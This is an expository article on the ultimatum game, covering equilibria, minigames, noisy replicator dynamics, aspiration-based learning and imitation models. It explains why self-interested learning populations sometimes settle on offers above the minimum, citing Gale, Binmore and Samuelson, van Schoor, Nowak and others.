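# The ultimatum game in learning populations: when self-interested agents settle on a fair split and when they do not

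## The ultimatum game and the problem of reaching agreement

The ultimatum game is a bargaining game for two players, played in a single round without haggling. The proposer offers a division of a sum of money, which the responder accepts or rejects. If the responder accepts, both take the shares offered; otherwise, both get nothing. Standard game theory predicts that the proposer will offer the smallest possible amount and that the responder will accept it. In practice, people offer about 40% on average and often reject much smaller offers.

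Economists and computer scientists have also run the game in populations of simulated agents that learn from experience. Many of these agents learn only from their own payoffs and have no notion of fairness, yet they do not reliably reach the theoretical prediction. Some populations settle on the minimum offer, some on an even split and others in between, and the result depends heavily on how the agents learn.

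### Rules and origin

Two players divide a sum of 1. The proposer offers the responder a share p, and the responder has an acceptance threshold q, the smallest share she will take. If p is at least q, the responder receives p and the proposer keeps 1 − p. Otherwise, both receive zero. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) uses this notation. The single threshold is a mild simplification because it rules out responders who take 30% but refuse 60%, a few of whom do appear in experiments.

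John Harsanyi described ultimatum games in 1961 as bargaining in which one side can commit itself in advance to insist on its terms. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) reported the first experiment two decades later in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, trace it to a workshop in September 1977 whose organisers offered game theorists and social psychologists money to run experiments. Güth received 1,000 German marks. He knew of earlier experiments in which people had divided rewards evenly, and he wondered whether they would still do so in a situation with the least possible strategy. Falk, in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, reports that the sums were 4 or 10 marks, the mean of the 21 offers was 37%, and seven proposers offered exactly half. Güth and Kocher use "fair" only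 for that even division, which is useful because the field tends to use the word loosely.

### Forty equilibria and one prediction

The ultimatum game has many Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, divide the sum into 40 units and let the proposer offer any whole number from 1 to 40. An offer of 15 and a responder's threshold of 15 form one equilibrium. If the proposer lowers his offer to 14, the deal fails and he loses his 25 units; if he raises it to 16, he gives up an extra unit. If the responder raises her threshold to 16, she loses her 15 units; if she lowers it, she still gets 15. The same reasoning applies when the offer and threshold are both 3, 20 or 37.

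A pair is not an equilibrium if the offer and threshold differ. If the offer is above the threshold, the proposer can keep more by lowering the offer. If it is below the threshold, the responder can gain at least one unit by lowering the threshold to match. The equilibria are therefore exactly the 40 pairs in which the offer equals the threshold (p = q in the notation above).

Subgame perfection removes 39 of these equilibria. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that contains no threat the player would be worse off carrying out. Once an offer of 3 is on the table, the responder chooses between 3 units and none, so a threshold of 15 would require her to give up 3 units. Only a threshold of 1 avoids such a loss for every offer, and the best offer against it is 1. *Ultimatum game* (Aleksanyan, Allahverdyan and Bardakhchyan, 2023) uses the standard term "non-credible" for the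 responder's threat to reject at every other equilibrium. *Human-inspired computational fairness* (De Jong and Tuyls, 2010) loosely calls the minimal offer "the Nash equilibrium", though it is one of many.

The argument for the minimal offer assumes that players reason their way to a strategy. The proposer has to believe only that the responder will avoid weakly dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. Gale and colleagues admit that this argument looks conclusive at first glance, but they object that players, in the laboratory or elsewhere, mostly arrive at their behaviour by trial and error. Trial and error eliminates a bad strategy only if it loses money often enough to matter, and a smaller version of the game makes it easy to work out how often that happens.

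### The game with two offers

In the ultimatum minigame, the proposer chooses between a high offer that every responder accepts and a low offer that some responders refuse. If the pie is 10, the high offer 5 and the low offer 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the proposer's first.

| | Responder accepts any offer | Responder refuses the low offer |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer offers 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
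| Proposer offers 1 | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

A proposer who offers 5 earns 5 for certain. If a share y of responders accepts the low offer, a proposer who offers 1 earns 9 with probability y and nothing otherwise, which averages 9y. Offering 5 therefore earns more on average when y is below 5/9, or about 56%. For proposers to stay at the even split, slightly more than 44% of responders must refuse the low offer.

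The equilibria of the full game reduce here to a point and a line. At the point, every proposer offers 1 and every responder accepts. Along the line, every proposer offers 5, and the share of responders who would accept an offer of 1 can be anything from zero to 5/9.

The figure of 5/9 depends only on the offers chosen. For a pie of 1 with a high offer h and a low offer l, the threshold is (1 − h)/(1 − l). Gale and colleagues used a pie of 4 with offers of 2 and 1, which gives 2/3. With offers of 5 and 4 out of 10, the threshold is 5/6, so just over one in six responders refusing the lower offer is enough to deter it. Offers of 4 and 1 out of 10 give 2/3 again. When the low offer is 1, it therefore takes fewer refusers to hold proposers at 40% than at 50%, because a proposer who already keeps 6 has less reason to risk refusal to keep 9.

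Anyone who reports a result from a minigame has thus already chosen a threshold by choosing the offers. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* also argues that a minigame on its own is an unsatisfactory guide to the full game. The full game contains one minigame for each equilibrium that is not subgame-perfect, and the two-offer analysis is more useful when the analyst explicitly relates it to these minigames.

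### A threat that is free while it works

How much a responder loses by refusing low offers depends on how many proposers make them. Refusers and accepters both earn 5 when offered 5, but when offered 1, accepters earn 1 and refusers earn nothing. If every proposer offers 1, refusers will not last long. If half of them do, accepters average 3 and refusers 2.5. If one proposer in a hundred does, the averages are 4.96 and 4.95. If no proposer does, refusers and accepters earn the same.

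As long as the threat to refuse low offers keeps offers high, responders don't have to carry it out, so it doesn't lower their payoffs. It also gives them no advantage over responders who would accept low offers, because all responders receive the high offers that the threat sustains. Responders therefore have no incentive to keep the threat or to drop it.

Proposers get much clearer feedback. When y is 40%, a low offer earns 3.6 on average, while a fair offer always earns 5, and a learner will soon detect a difference that large.

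Suppose that proposers in a population make high offers while the mix of responders drifts. Nobody's income changes until the share of accepters passes 5/9. Beyond that point, low offers earn proposers more than high ones, so proposers start to make them. Refusers lose a unit on each low offer, so some become accepters, which makes low offers more profitable still. This continues until offers fall to the minimum. No comparable force pushes offers back up, because a refuser who faces low offers loses a unit in every game.

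Whether learners keep making high offers depends on what influences responders when payoffs barely do. This may be drift (change in the mix of strategies caused by noise), a reputation for refusing offers, or memory of the last round. *Reward and Punishment in Minigames* (Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak, 2001) expresses this algebraically. Four payoff differences govern the dynamics of a two-by-two game like this one, and in the ultimatum minigame one of them is exactly zero. A very small change to the rules can make that difference positive or negative, which can change the long-run outcome. This is a large part of why modest modelling choices have such large effects in this game.

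### The agreement dilemma, and whether it is a social dilemma

The problem the players face can be called an "agreement dilemma", though the term has no established definition in the literature. Both players gain from any deal, and each can gain more by holding out for a larger share, but if their demands are incompatible, both get nothing. A buyer and a seller who would both profit at any price between 100 and 200 face the same problem if each insists on most of the difference.

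In the 40-unit game, every matching pair shares out the whole pie, so waste comes only from a mismatch. The two players rank the matching pairs in exactly opposite orders. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* similarly describes bargaining problems as settings with several norms that are each efficient but incompatible with one another. A population used to offers of 20% and a population used to offers of 50% can both do well among themselves, but agreement can fail when a proposer from the first meets a responder from the second. If both sides state their demands at the same time, neither can adjust to the other's. De Jong and Tuyls stress that the best offer depends completely on the responder's threshold, which the proposer may not know.

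Researchers disagree about whether the ultimatum game is a social dilemma, as the prisoner's dilemma is. De Jong and Tuyls count it as one but acknowledge that others do not, citing Larrick and Blount's *The claiming effect* (1997), whose title contrasts social dilemmas with ultimatum games.

The textbook definitions support those who doubt that the ultimatum game is a social dilemma. *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas* (Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2024) gives two. Dawes's definition, from the 1970s, requires that each player have a dominant strategy, one that is better whatever the other does, and that everybody end up worse off than necessary when all players use theirs. In the minigame, an accepted low offer gives the proposer 9 and the responder 1. Moving to 5 each helps the responder but hurts the proposer, so they could not both do better.

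The ultimatum game does not quite meet Liebrand's looser definition, which drops the requirement of dominant strategies. The definition still requires that both players do better when both cooperate than when both defect. The game meets this condition if refusal counts as the responder's way of defecting, since both players do better with 5 each than with 0 each. But Liebrand also requires that cooperation be dominant for neither player, and accepting every offer is weakly dominant for the responder.

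The argument in favour comes from Sigmund and colleagues. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which players can send each other gifts at a cost to themselves. They then let each player pay to fine a partner who sent nothing. The ultimatum minigame is a special case of this extended game. The gift is making the high offer instead of the low one, which costs the proposer 4 with the numbers above. The fine is refusing the low offer, which costs the responder 1 and the proposer 9.

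The mapping is exact, but giving does not increase total earnings in the ultimatum game. In the general gift game, the recipient gains more than the donor gives up, so a population that gives is richer than one that does not. In the ultimatum game, the recipient gains exactly what the proposer gives up, so the size of an accepted offer does not change the total, and only rejections reduce it. Two players who take turns as proposer and always offer 5 earn 10 each over two games. Two players who always offer 1, and always accept it, also earn 10 each, 9 as proposer and 1 as recipient.

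The mapping does preserve the incentives to switch strategies, because these don't depend on the size of the recipient's benefit as long as players know nothing of each other's past. The two games are therefore equivalent for studying which strategies spread, but not for studying whether selfishness makes everybody poorer. Güth and Kocher make a similar distinction. They point out that unselfish play in a prisoner's dilemma may come from a wish for efficiency, whereas a responder who rejects a positive offer destroys money, which no wish for efficiency can explain.

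### How people play

De Jong and Tuyls cite meta-analyses in which the average offer is about 40% and responders reject about 16% of offers. Güth and Kocher give an average of 40–50%, with the even split as the most common single offer. The sources differ more on offers below 20%. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) states that about half of responders reject them, while Güth and Kocher write that acceptance falls quickly towards zero in that range.

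On either account, a tiny offer is likely to earn the proposer little. Güth and Kocher report that, at the rejection rates observed in experiments, proposers earn the most by offering half or around 40%, so a proposer with no interest in fairness might well offer that much. Self-interest has more trouble explaining responders, because refusing an offer in a one-off game with a stranger only loses them money. Offers that match responders' thresholds are never rejected, so a steady rejection rate of 16% suggests that people's thresholds differ, or that players have not finished learning about each other.

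Work in hunter-gatherer societies found that typical offers, and the offers responders accept, differ substantially between cultures, although people everywhere tended to depart from the minimal offer. Offers also vary with circumstances within a single culture. When Güth and Tietz auctioned off the two roles, proposers paid about twice as much as responders for their positions. Equal splits nearly vanished, and responders received around a third of the total.

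### Built-in fairness and self-interested learning

One way to explain such behaviour is to give players a taste for fairness. In *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025), players have social preferences and moral concerns as well as an interest in money. As both the preferences and the concerns grow stronger, the set of equilibria shrinks and the lowest offers and thresholds in it rise. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) gives Q-learners, agents that keep a running estimate of each action's value, a fairness objective in addition to their own payoff. Other modellers use inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes.

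Gale and colleagues think that this approach can justify almost any split, given a suitable notion of fairness, and does not explain where that notion came from. They suspect that players reach an equilibrium by trial and error and call it fair afterwards. Güth and Kocher, by contrast, think that responders plainly compare their share with the proposer's, and that noise or confusion cannot account for the refusal of substantial sums. Aleksanyan and colleagues see refusal as a sensible way to put pressure on the proposer whenever the responder regrets losing the offer less than the proposer regrets not having offered more.

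Simulations can test whether fair offers require a taste for fairness. A self-interested agent learns only from its own payoff, with no term for fairness or for what the other player gets. If a population of such agents settles on offers of 40%, a taste for fairness is not necessary for that result, but the simulation cannot show whether people have one. A high offer is much less surprising if the modeller has written that taste into the payoffs.

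Self-interested agents can learn in several ways. In imitation, players copy others who earn more. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness versus reason in the ultimatum game*, used an evolutionary model to show that fairness can spread if proposers have some information about which deals a responder accepted before. In reinforcement, an agent repeats more often the actions that have paid it well. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Games*, asked how much of human behaviour very simple models of adaptation can explain. In sampling, a player tries each option a few times and adopts the one that did best.

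All of these rules give a responder little to learn from when her threshold does not affect her payoff. When everyone offers 5, an imitator finds no responder richer than herself to copy, a reinforcement learner gets the same reward whether her threshold is 1 or 5, and a sampler who tries both finds that they earn the same. Even the way a modeller breaks ties can therefore affect the outcome.

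## Noisy replicator dynamics in large populations

Threatening to refuse low offers costs responders nothing as long as the threat works. But if some proposers keep making low offers by accident, responders who refuse them keep losing a little money, which gives them a reason to learn to accept. Gale and colleagues tested whether this would eliminate the threat in the 40-unit game, using a single equation that combines learning and error. In many of their runs the threat survived, but the offer it protected was about 9 units out of 40, well short of an even split.

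### Learning and error in one equation

The model has two infinitely large populations, one of proposers and one of responders. At any moment each player has one of the 40 offers or thresholds. A strategy's payoff is whatever it earns on average against a random member of the other population. Let xᵢ be the share of proposers who offer i, πᵢ the payoff of that offer, and π̄ the average payoff of all proposers. The replicator equation is

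dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)

The left-hand side is the rate at which the offer's share changes. The bracket is the offer's payoff minus the average payoff. The factor xᵢ is there because players copy one another, and a rare strategy has few users to copy. If 10% of proposers make an offer that earns 2 units more than average, its share grows at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time. An offer that nobody makes stays at zero, however much it would earn. Responders follow the same kind of equation, which makes 80 equations in all.

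The equation comes from biology, where payoffs are numbers of offspring, but Gale and colleagues show that a simple kind of learning leads to it too. Every so often a player compares his payoff with an aspiration level drawn at random from a fixed range. If the payoff falls short, he copies a randomly chosen member of his own population, without needing to know what anyone else earns. Strategies with lower payoffs become less common because their users fall short of their aspiration levels more often.

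Suppose all 40 offers and all 40 thresholds start out equally common. The even split is the best offer at first. Half of the responders accept it, so it earns 10 on average, while an offer of 9 earns about 7. This doesn't last, because demanding responders do badly. Against the initial mix of offers, a threshold of 30 earns 9.6 on average and a threshold of 20 earns 15.75, but a threshold of 9 earns 19.6 and a threshold of 1 earns 20.5. Selection therefore removes the most demanding responders quickly but has little effect on the relative numbers of the least demanding ones. Proposers lower their offers as the demanding responders disappear, until they reach thresholds that selection has barely affected. Without noise, the population settles at an offer of 9.

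That result is not worth much on its own. Once low offers have died out, nothing tests the responders who would refuse them. Gale and colleagues therefore add noise, which keeps every strategy in play:

dxᵢ/dt = (1 − δ)xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄) + δ(θᵢ − xᵢ)

Here δ is the share of proposers who misread the game when they learn, and so pick up a habit that suits some other game. Such a proposer adopts offer i with probability θᵢ, which is 1/40 for every offer in most of the runs. The first term is the old learning process, slightly weakened because only a share 1 − δ of players take part in it. The second term pulls each xᵢ towards θᵢ, so it raises the share of rare offers and lowers that of common ones. Responders have the same equation with their own δ. When payoffs are so similar that the first term is close to zero, the second term produces drift.

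### Fixed noise

Gale and colleagues ran these equations from the uniform start until the shares stopped changing in the first 15 decimal places. By then, nearly all proposers were making the same offer. The entries below show that offer, out of 40.

| Responders' noise | Proposers' noise 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1% | 2 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
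| 0.1% | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

When proposers and responders are equally noisy, the population settles on an offer of 7. The offer is 9 when responders are noisier and between 1 and 3 when proposers are noisier. The absolute amount of noise hardly matters, since the offer is 7 whether one player in ten or one in ten thousand on each side is confused.

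Responders end up with a range of thresholds. In populations where the offer is 9, a significant fraction of responders would accept each lower offer, and almost none insist on more. But enough would refuse 8 to make undercutting unprofitable. Rejections almost never happen, unlike in laboratory experiments.

### Why the noisier side matters

The 80 equations are too many to solve by hand, so Gale and colleagues explain the pattern with the two-offer game in which the pie is 4, the high offer 2 and the low offer 1. Let x be the share of proposers who offer 2 and y the share of responders who would accept 1. Leaving out the factors 1 − δ, which are close to 1 when noise is small, the equations are

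dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y) + δₚ(½ − x)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x) + δᵣ(½ − y)

where δₚ is the proposers' noise and δᵣ the responders'. High offers pay better as long as y is below 2/3. The factor 1 − x in the second line is the share of low offers, the only ones that test responders.

When nearly all proposers offer 2 and y, the share of responders who accept low offers, is slightly above one half, confused proposers still make a few low offers. These earn less than high offers, so selection keeps their share at roughly δₚ/(2(2 − 3y)), where δₚ is the proposers' noise level. A responder loses 1 unit by refusing a low offer, so selection slightly favours accepting, in proportion to the proposers' noise. Confused responders choose at random between accepting and refusing, which pushes y back towards one half in proportion to the responders' noise. High offers survive if this push can hold y below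 2/3.

The threat to refuse low offers can't survive if proposers and responders are equally noisy. Even at the mix of responders most favourable to the threat, with about 59% accepting low offers, selection towards accepting is 5.8 times as strong as the opposing effect of noise. Responders therefore have to be at least 5.8 times as noisy as proposers (the exact figure is 3 + 2√2). If they are ten times as noisy, the population can settle at about 53% accepters and 47% refusers, with nearly all offers high. A disturbance that raises the share of accepters above about 64% makes offers fall to the minimum. Halving both kinds of noise weakens the two opposing effects equally, so only the ratio matters when noise is small.

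The minimal offer is stable too, whatever the ratio, so noisy responders make a second outcome possible without ruling out the first.

The critical ratio depends on the offers in the minigame. For a pie of 10 with offers of 5 and 1, the same calculation gives about 18, so an even split is much harder to protect. For some payoffs no ratio is enough. Gale and colleagues point out that if a successful low offer earned the proposer 5 instead of 3, low offers would earn more than high ones once over 40% of responders accepted them, and drift towards one half would carry the population past that point. The threat to refuse low offers could then survive only if confused responders mostly refused. Whether an even split can last therefore depends partly on the "one half" in the noise term, though that value looks neutral.

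Gale and colleagues expect a similar result from almost any learning rule under which a strategy's growth rate rises smoothly with its payoff advantage. The result fails if all responders switch at once to the better strategy, however small its advantage, because drift then has no effect.

The account does have one success outside the ultimatum game, in the Best Shot game. There, the first player can pay for a public good or leave it to the second, who then does better by paying than by going without. Gale and colleagues reduce the game to two choices for each player and find that the second player's threat not to pay works only if about 89% of second players would carry it out. Drift towards one half cannot keep the share that high. In experiments by Prasnikar and Roth, people played close to the subgame-perfect equilibrium in Best Shot and far from it in the ultimatum game. Prasnikar and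 Roth thought that strategic considerations had overwhelmed fairness in Best Shot, but drift produces the same contrast without any appeal to fairness.

### From two offers back to forty

This explanation does not account for a difference between the two games. In the minigame, responders must be nearly six times as noisy as proposers, while in the full game equal noise is enough to sustain an offer of 7. Van Schoor (2025), in *Evolutionary Models of the Ultimatum Game*, shows that the problem is more serious, because noise in the full game seems to have the opposite effect to the one the explanation requires.

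An offer of 9 leaves the proposer 31. Offering 8 would leave him 32 if accepted, so he has reason to offer 9 only if the risk that responders refuse 8 is at least 1 in 32, or about 3.1%. Responders who insist on more than 9 have practically died out, so the refusers must be those whose threshold is exactly 9. Uniform noise pulls the share of every threshold towards 1/40, or 2.5%, which would be too low to sustain the equilibrium. But in van Schoor's simulation with responders ten times as noisy as proposers, the share with a threshold of 9 settled at about 10.5%.

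This is because many confused responders land on thresholds above 9, earn almost nothing, and soon return to lower thresholds by copying. The result depends on the mix among responders with thresholds from 1 to 9. Within that group, noise pulls each threshold's share towards 1/9, or about 11%, which is well above the share needed.

The same comparison works for any offer e. The required share of responders at threshold e is 1/(41 − e), and noise pulls the actual share towards 1/e. These values are 2.9% and 14% for an offer of 7, and 4.8% and 5% for an offer of 20. For an offer of 21 the required share is the larger of the two, so no amount of noise can protect that offer. The even split is therefore the highest offer that uniform noise could protect, and van Schoor notes that this would take extremely noisy responders.

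This also explains the gap between the two games. In the minigame the corresponding figures are one third and one half, which are much closer together than 2.9% and 14%. Van Schoor also simulated each population 650 times against varied opponents, with an offer of 7 as the test case. Where proposers settled depended almost entirely on the share of responders at threshold 7, and where responders settled depended nearly as much on the share of proposers offering 7. Near an equilibrium, then, the full game behaves like a minigame if one leaves out the higher offers and thresholds and uses the right numbers. Van Schoor does not claim that this holds away from an equilibrium.

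### Noise that depends on the stakes

Everything so far assumes that responders are at least as noisy as proposers, and Gale and colleagues have an argument for why they should be. People pay more attention to a game when more depends on it, so a population should make fewer errors when its stakes are high. They set each population's noise to

δ = αβ/(α + λ)

where λ is the difference between the best and worst average payoffs available to that population. Noise reaches its maximum, β, when nothing is at stake, and falls as λ rises. The constant α controls how fast it falls.

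Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.1. At an offer of 9, a proposer can earn 31 or nothing, so his noise is 0.1/(1 + 31), or about 0.003. A responder can earn 9 or nothing, so hers is 0.1/(1 + 9), or 0.01. Responders are therefore about three times as noisy as proposers. At the minimal offer, the stakes are 39 for the proposer and 1 for the responder, and responders are twenty times as noisy. Gale and colleagues tried 16 combinations of α and β from the uniform start, and the offer settled at 9 every time.

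The assumption seems reasonable when measured by money alone, but it helps responders only while they get the smaller share. At an even split, both sides have 20 at stake and are equally noisy, so the mechanism does not protect that split.

The outcome also depends on where the population starts. Gale and colleagues ran 1,600 further simulations with α = 1 and β = 0.1, in each of which all proposers began with the same offer and all responders with the same threshold. When the initial offer and threshold were both at least 10, the offer nearly always ended at 10, a quarter of the total. This happened even when everyone began by offering and demanding exactly half. When responders began with a threshold below 10, offers ended at that threshold. For example, when the initial threshold was 3, offers ended at 3 whether proposers began by offering 1 or 24.

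### Confused players who prefer an even split

Replacing uniform noise with noise that favors the even split hardly changed the outcome. Real people who aren't paying attention might well split things evenly, so Gale and colleagues tried giving the even split up to 95% of the probability in the noise term, for both offers and thresholds.

When everyone offers 9, a responder with a threshold of 20 earns nothing and soon copies somebody else, so confused responders never become common enough at 20 to deter lower offers. The noise that affects the final offer is among thresholds at or below the prevailing offer, where payoffs are almost identical. The final offer falls if this noise shifts towards zero and rises if it shifts towards somewhat higher thresholds.

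Van Schoor reran the test with noise of 0.1 in both populations, but with about half of the confused players choosing 20, an even split. The offer stayed at 7 when this tendency to choose 20 applied to both populations, rose to 9 when it applied only to proposers, and fell to 6 when it applied only to responders. Responders get less when the confused ones among them default to demanding an even split, because those who choose 20 don't add to the drift among low thresholds, the only place where noise helps responders.

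Gale and colleagues claim that learning can easily leave a population far from the minimal offer, which is much weaker than explaining why people offer 40%. Nor is 9 out of 40 a prediction about people. They are "anxious that our results not be remembered for this number", since other specifications give other numbers.

### How long is the long run?

Gale and colleagues distinguish four time spans. In the short run, people follow whatever norm the situation brings to mind. In the medium run they start to learn, and in the long run learning may settle on an equilibrium. In what they call the ultralong run, random shocks occasionally knock the population from one basin of attraction into another. They expect the ultralong run to favor the subgame-perfect equilibrium, but guess that it takes far too long to matter for any experiment.

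In the medium run, noise levels appear to make little difference. When stability was tested to five decimal places instead of 15, every run from the uniform start appeared to settle at 7 or 9, including those that later fell to the minimum. Most got there after players had reviewed their strategies about a dozen times.

Gale and colleagues use the short run to connect the model with human play. Everyday bargaining rarely gives one side all the power, so a norm that developed there should give responders more than a norm adapted to the bare ultimatum game. People would then arrive in the laboratory offering more than 20%, and begin learning inside the basin of attraction of the model's high-offer equilibrium. Gale and colleagues more or less admit that this is a guess about history. Their account also implies that offers should fall with experience. Van Schoor reports some support for the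 learning part, since proposers in experiments adapt faster than responders, as the model requires. But Cooper and Dutcher (2011) found that responders reject very low offers slightly more often in later rounds, which the model cannot produce because refusing an offer can only lose money.

Finite populations may also reach the ultralong run sooner than its name suggests. The equations describe infinite populations, in which individual accidents cancel out. Van Schoor simulated finite populations whose members imitate others, favouring strategies that pay well, with equal noise of 0.1. With 100 million players on each side, offers followed the equations, moving from 9 to 8 to 7 with long pauses between steps. With a million, they still stopped at 7. With 100,000, they eventually fell to 6. With 1,000, they had fallen to 2 by the time the largest population reached 7, and they stayed at 2.

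The share of responders at the critical threshold fluctuates by chance, and in a small population it eventually falls so low that proposers reduce their offers. Offers almost never rise again afterwards. In 215 runs with 520 players on each side and responders ten times as noisy as proposers, van Schoor saw no move from a lower offer to a higher one. The model can therefore explain why offers above the minimum last a long time, but in populations of realistic size it doesn't explain why they should last indefinitely or how they arose.

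### Objections to the noise

The equal-noise result also depends on the choice of replicator equation. Binmore and Samuelson earlier used a version that divides each strategy's payoff advantage by the population's average payoff. With equal noise, that version ends at an offer of 2 instead of 7. Van Schoor attributes the difference to players in the standard version revising their strategies faster when their population earns more. At an offer of 9, proposers earn about 3.4 times as much as responders, so they already learn faster before anyone adjusts the noise. Making responders ten times as noisy as well has the same effect as letting proposers revise nearly 38 times as often. Van Schoor finds that hard to justify, and it does seem to count the same advantage twice.

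Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, object to having confused players draw a strategy evenly from the whole range. Such a draw is on average close to an even split, whatever the player was doing before, so when most thresholds are low, errors raise them more often than they lower them. Akdeniz and van Veelen think this bias is the main source of the result, rather than the low cost of refusing small offers. They replace the even draw with small errors in either direction around a player's current strategy, and report that the results change significantly.

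Akdeniz and van Veelen's other objection is harder to answer by changing the noise. In all models of this type, a responder with a lower threshold never earns less than one with a higher threshold, so the higher a threshold is, the rarer it should be. Experiments do not show that pattern. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that refusing must bring some benefit that these models leave out, such as better offers later from proposers who have heard about the refusal.

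Uriarte (2003), in *A Model of Evolutionary Drift*, keeps drift but gives it a different cause. Some players in this model are more confident in a strategy when more of their own population uses it, and are more likely to abandon a rare one. With suitable parameters, this kind of drift can hold populations at equilibria that match the laboratory data better, regardless of how play began. However, this also gives a modeller who can choose the form of drift considerable control over the outcome.

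### Players who must change when disappointed

Carpenter and Matthews (2005), in *No Switchbacks*, keep the noise but change the learning rule. In the aspiration model, a disappointed player copies a random member of his own population, who may well be using the strategy that just disappointed him. If all proposers make the high offer, even the disappointed ones keep making it. Carpenter and Matthews instead require disappointed players to switch strategies. In the two-offer game with a pie of 4, a disappointed proposer who offered 2 must offer 1 next time, and a disappointed responder who refused must accept.

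When proposers' aspirations are drawn uniformly from 0 to 3 and responders' from 0 to 2, a single stable outcome replaces the two in the standard model. In it, half of the proposers offer 2, and two thirds of responders accept an offer of 1.

One can check this by counting the players who abandon each strategy. A high offer always earns 2, which is below a third of the possible aspirations, so a third of the proposers who make it are disappointed. A low offer earns 3 two thirds of the time, which also averages 2, so the same fraction of low offerers are disappointed. The two groups of proposers are equally large, so the flows between them cancel. Among responders, accepters average 1.5 and refusers 1, so a quarter of accepters and half of refusers are disappointed. Since there are twice as many accepters as refusers, these flows cancel too.

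This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, because any responder who refuses would earn more by accepting. It persists because players keep changing strategies. However long the game has gone on, a third of the proposers who review their strategy change it, and responders still refuse some low offers. This is closer to experimental results than a population in which nobody rejects an offer. Noise makes little difference. If 10% of players in both populations misjudge whether they are satisfied, high offers rise from 50% to about 52%, and acceptance of low offers falls from 67% to about 62%.

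Aspirations matter much more under the new rule, where raising the top of the aspiration range for everyone changes where the population settles. In the standard model, this only slows learning. If aspirations are so high that almost everyone is disappointed, the new rule moves both shares towards one half regardless of the payoffs.

Carpenter and Matthews tested the rule on 96 students, who played the two-offer game for 20 rounds with changing partners. They gave players aspiration levels to meet in some sessions but not in others. The new rule predicted how play developed better than standard replicator dynamics. They also analysed a version in which players could base their strategy on their aspiration level, for instance by offering less when they needed more. The results differed somewhat but still favoured the rule under which disappointed players must change strategy.

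## Imitation in finite populations with mutation and reputation

Van Schoor found that chance alone can bring offers down in a small population. Other modellers also work with small populations, typically of 100 players, but let every player take both roles, so a strategy consists of an offer p and a threshold q. Players who earn more attract more imitators. Occasionally a player adopts a new strategy through a copying error or an experiment, which is called a mutation. The same models can describe biological reproduction, in which high earners leave more offspring.

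Because players copy whole strategies, an offer and a threshold spread together. A threshold that earns its owner nothing can still spread if it comes with a successful offer, or if it lowers rivals' payoffs more than the owner's. Offers in these models end up anywhere from about 1% to nearly the whole sum, depending on what players know about each other and how mutations arise.

### When proposers know nothing about responders

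Page and Nowak (2001), in *A Generalized Adaptive Dynamics Framework can Describe the Evolutionary Ultimatum Game*, simulated 100 players who each met every other player once in each role. Players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and each offspring inherited its parent's offer and threshold with random changes of up to half a percentage point. The starting strategies spanned 0 to 1, but offers and thresholds fell almost to zero.

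Suppose that offers are around 30% and thresholds around 20%. Every deal succeeds, so players who offer slightly less than the others earn more, and offers fall. Selection does not yet affect thresholds. Once the lowest offers fall below the highest thresholds, some deals fail, and selection favours both higher offers and lower thresholds until every offer is above every threshold again. Then offers start to fall again. Selection lowers thresholds a little each time this happens and never raises them.

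Proposers concede faster than responders. When a deal fails, the proposer loses 1 − p and the responder loses only about q. Both quantities appear in Page and Nowak's equations. When offers and thresholds meet at 20%, the pressure on proposers to offer more is four times the pressure on responders to accept less, which slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

Page and Nowak put the final average offer at about 1/N, where N is the population size, and credit Huck and Oechssler with a related argument about small groups. A strategy spreads if it earns more than the others, so a responder can benefit from lowering a rival's payoff. A responder who refuses an offer of x loses x, and the proposer loses 1 − x, which lowers the average payoff of the other N − 1 players by (1 − x)/(N − 1). Refusing gives the responder a relative advantage only if x is less than (1 − x)/(N − 1), which simplifies to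 x < 1/N. The cutoff is therefore 25% in a group of four and 1% among 100 players. Mutation also keeps some thresholds above zero in the simulation, and offers stay close to the highest of them.

The outcome is completely different if players must demand exactly what they offer. Raising this single number slightly wins a deal worth 1 − p as proposer and loses one worth p as responder, so it pays whenever p is below one half. Page and Nowak derive

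dp/dt = 1 − 2p − ε/2

where ε is the width of the range of strategies in the population. The number settles at 1/2 − ε/4, or 49% if strategies span four percentage points. Page and Nowak report that even a small fraction of players who offer what they demand is enough to produce fairness. Offers fall in the unrestricted game because a player can make high offers and still accept low ones.

### When word gets around

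Nowak and colleagues isolate the role of such players in a minigame with a high and a low offer, say 40% and 10%. *Minimal* players offer 10% and accept anything, *generous* players offer 40% and accept anything, and *firm* players offer 40% and refuse 10%.

When a firm player and a minimal player meet in both roles, only the firm player's offer is accepted, so the firm player gets 60 and the minimal player gets 40. In a population of just these two types, firm players take over unless minimal players make up more than 60% at the start. Generous players remove this advantage. They do as well as firm players while everyone offers 40%, so their numbers can grow by chance until low offers become profitable. A population that starts with any mixture of all three types ends up with only minimal players.

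Now suppose that high-offering proposers sometimes find out that a responder accepts low offers. If they find out a third of the time and then offer 10%, generous players receive 30% on average, while firm players still receive 40%. Because the two types no longer earn the same, the population no longer drifts between them, which is how minimal players got in. If only firm and minimal players are present, minimal players now win only if they make up more than 70% of the population at the start. Both outcomes are still stable, but Nowak and colleagues show that random disturbances favour the firm one in the long run.

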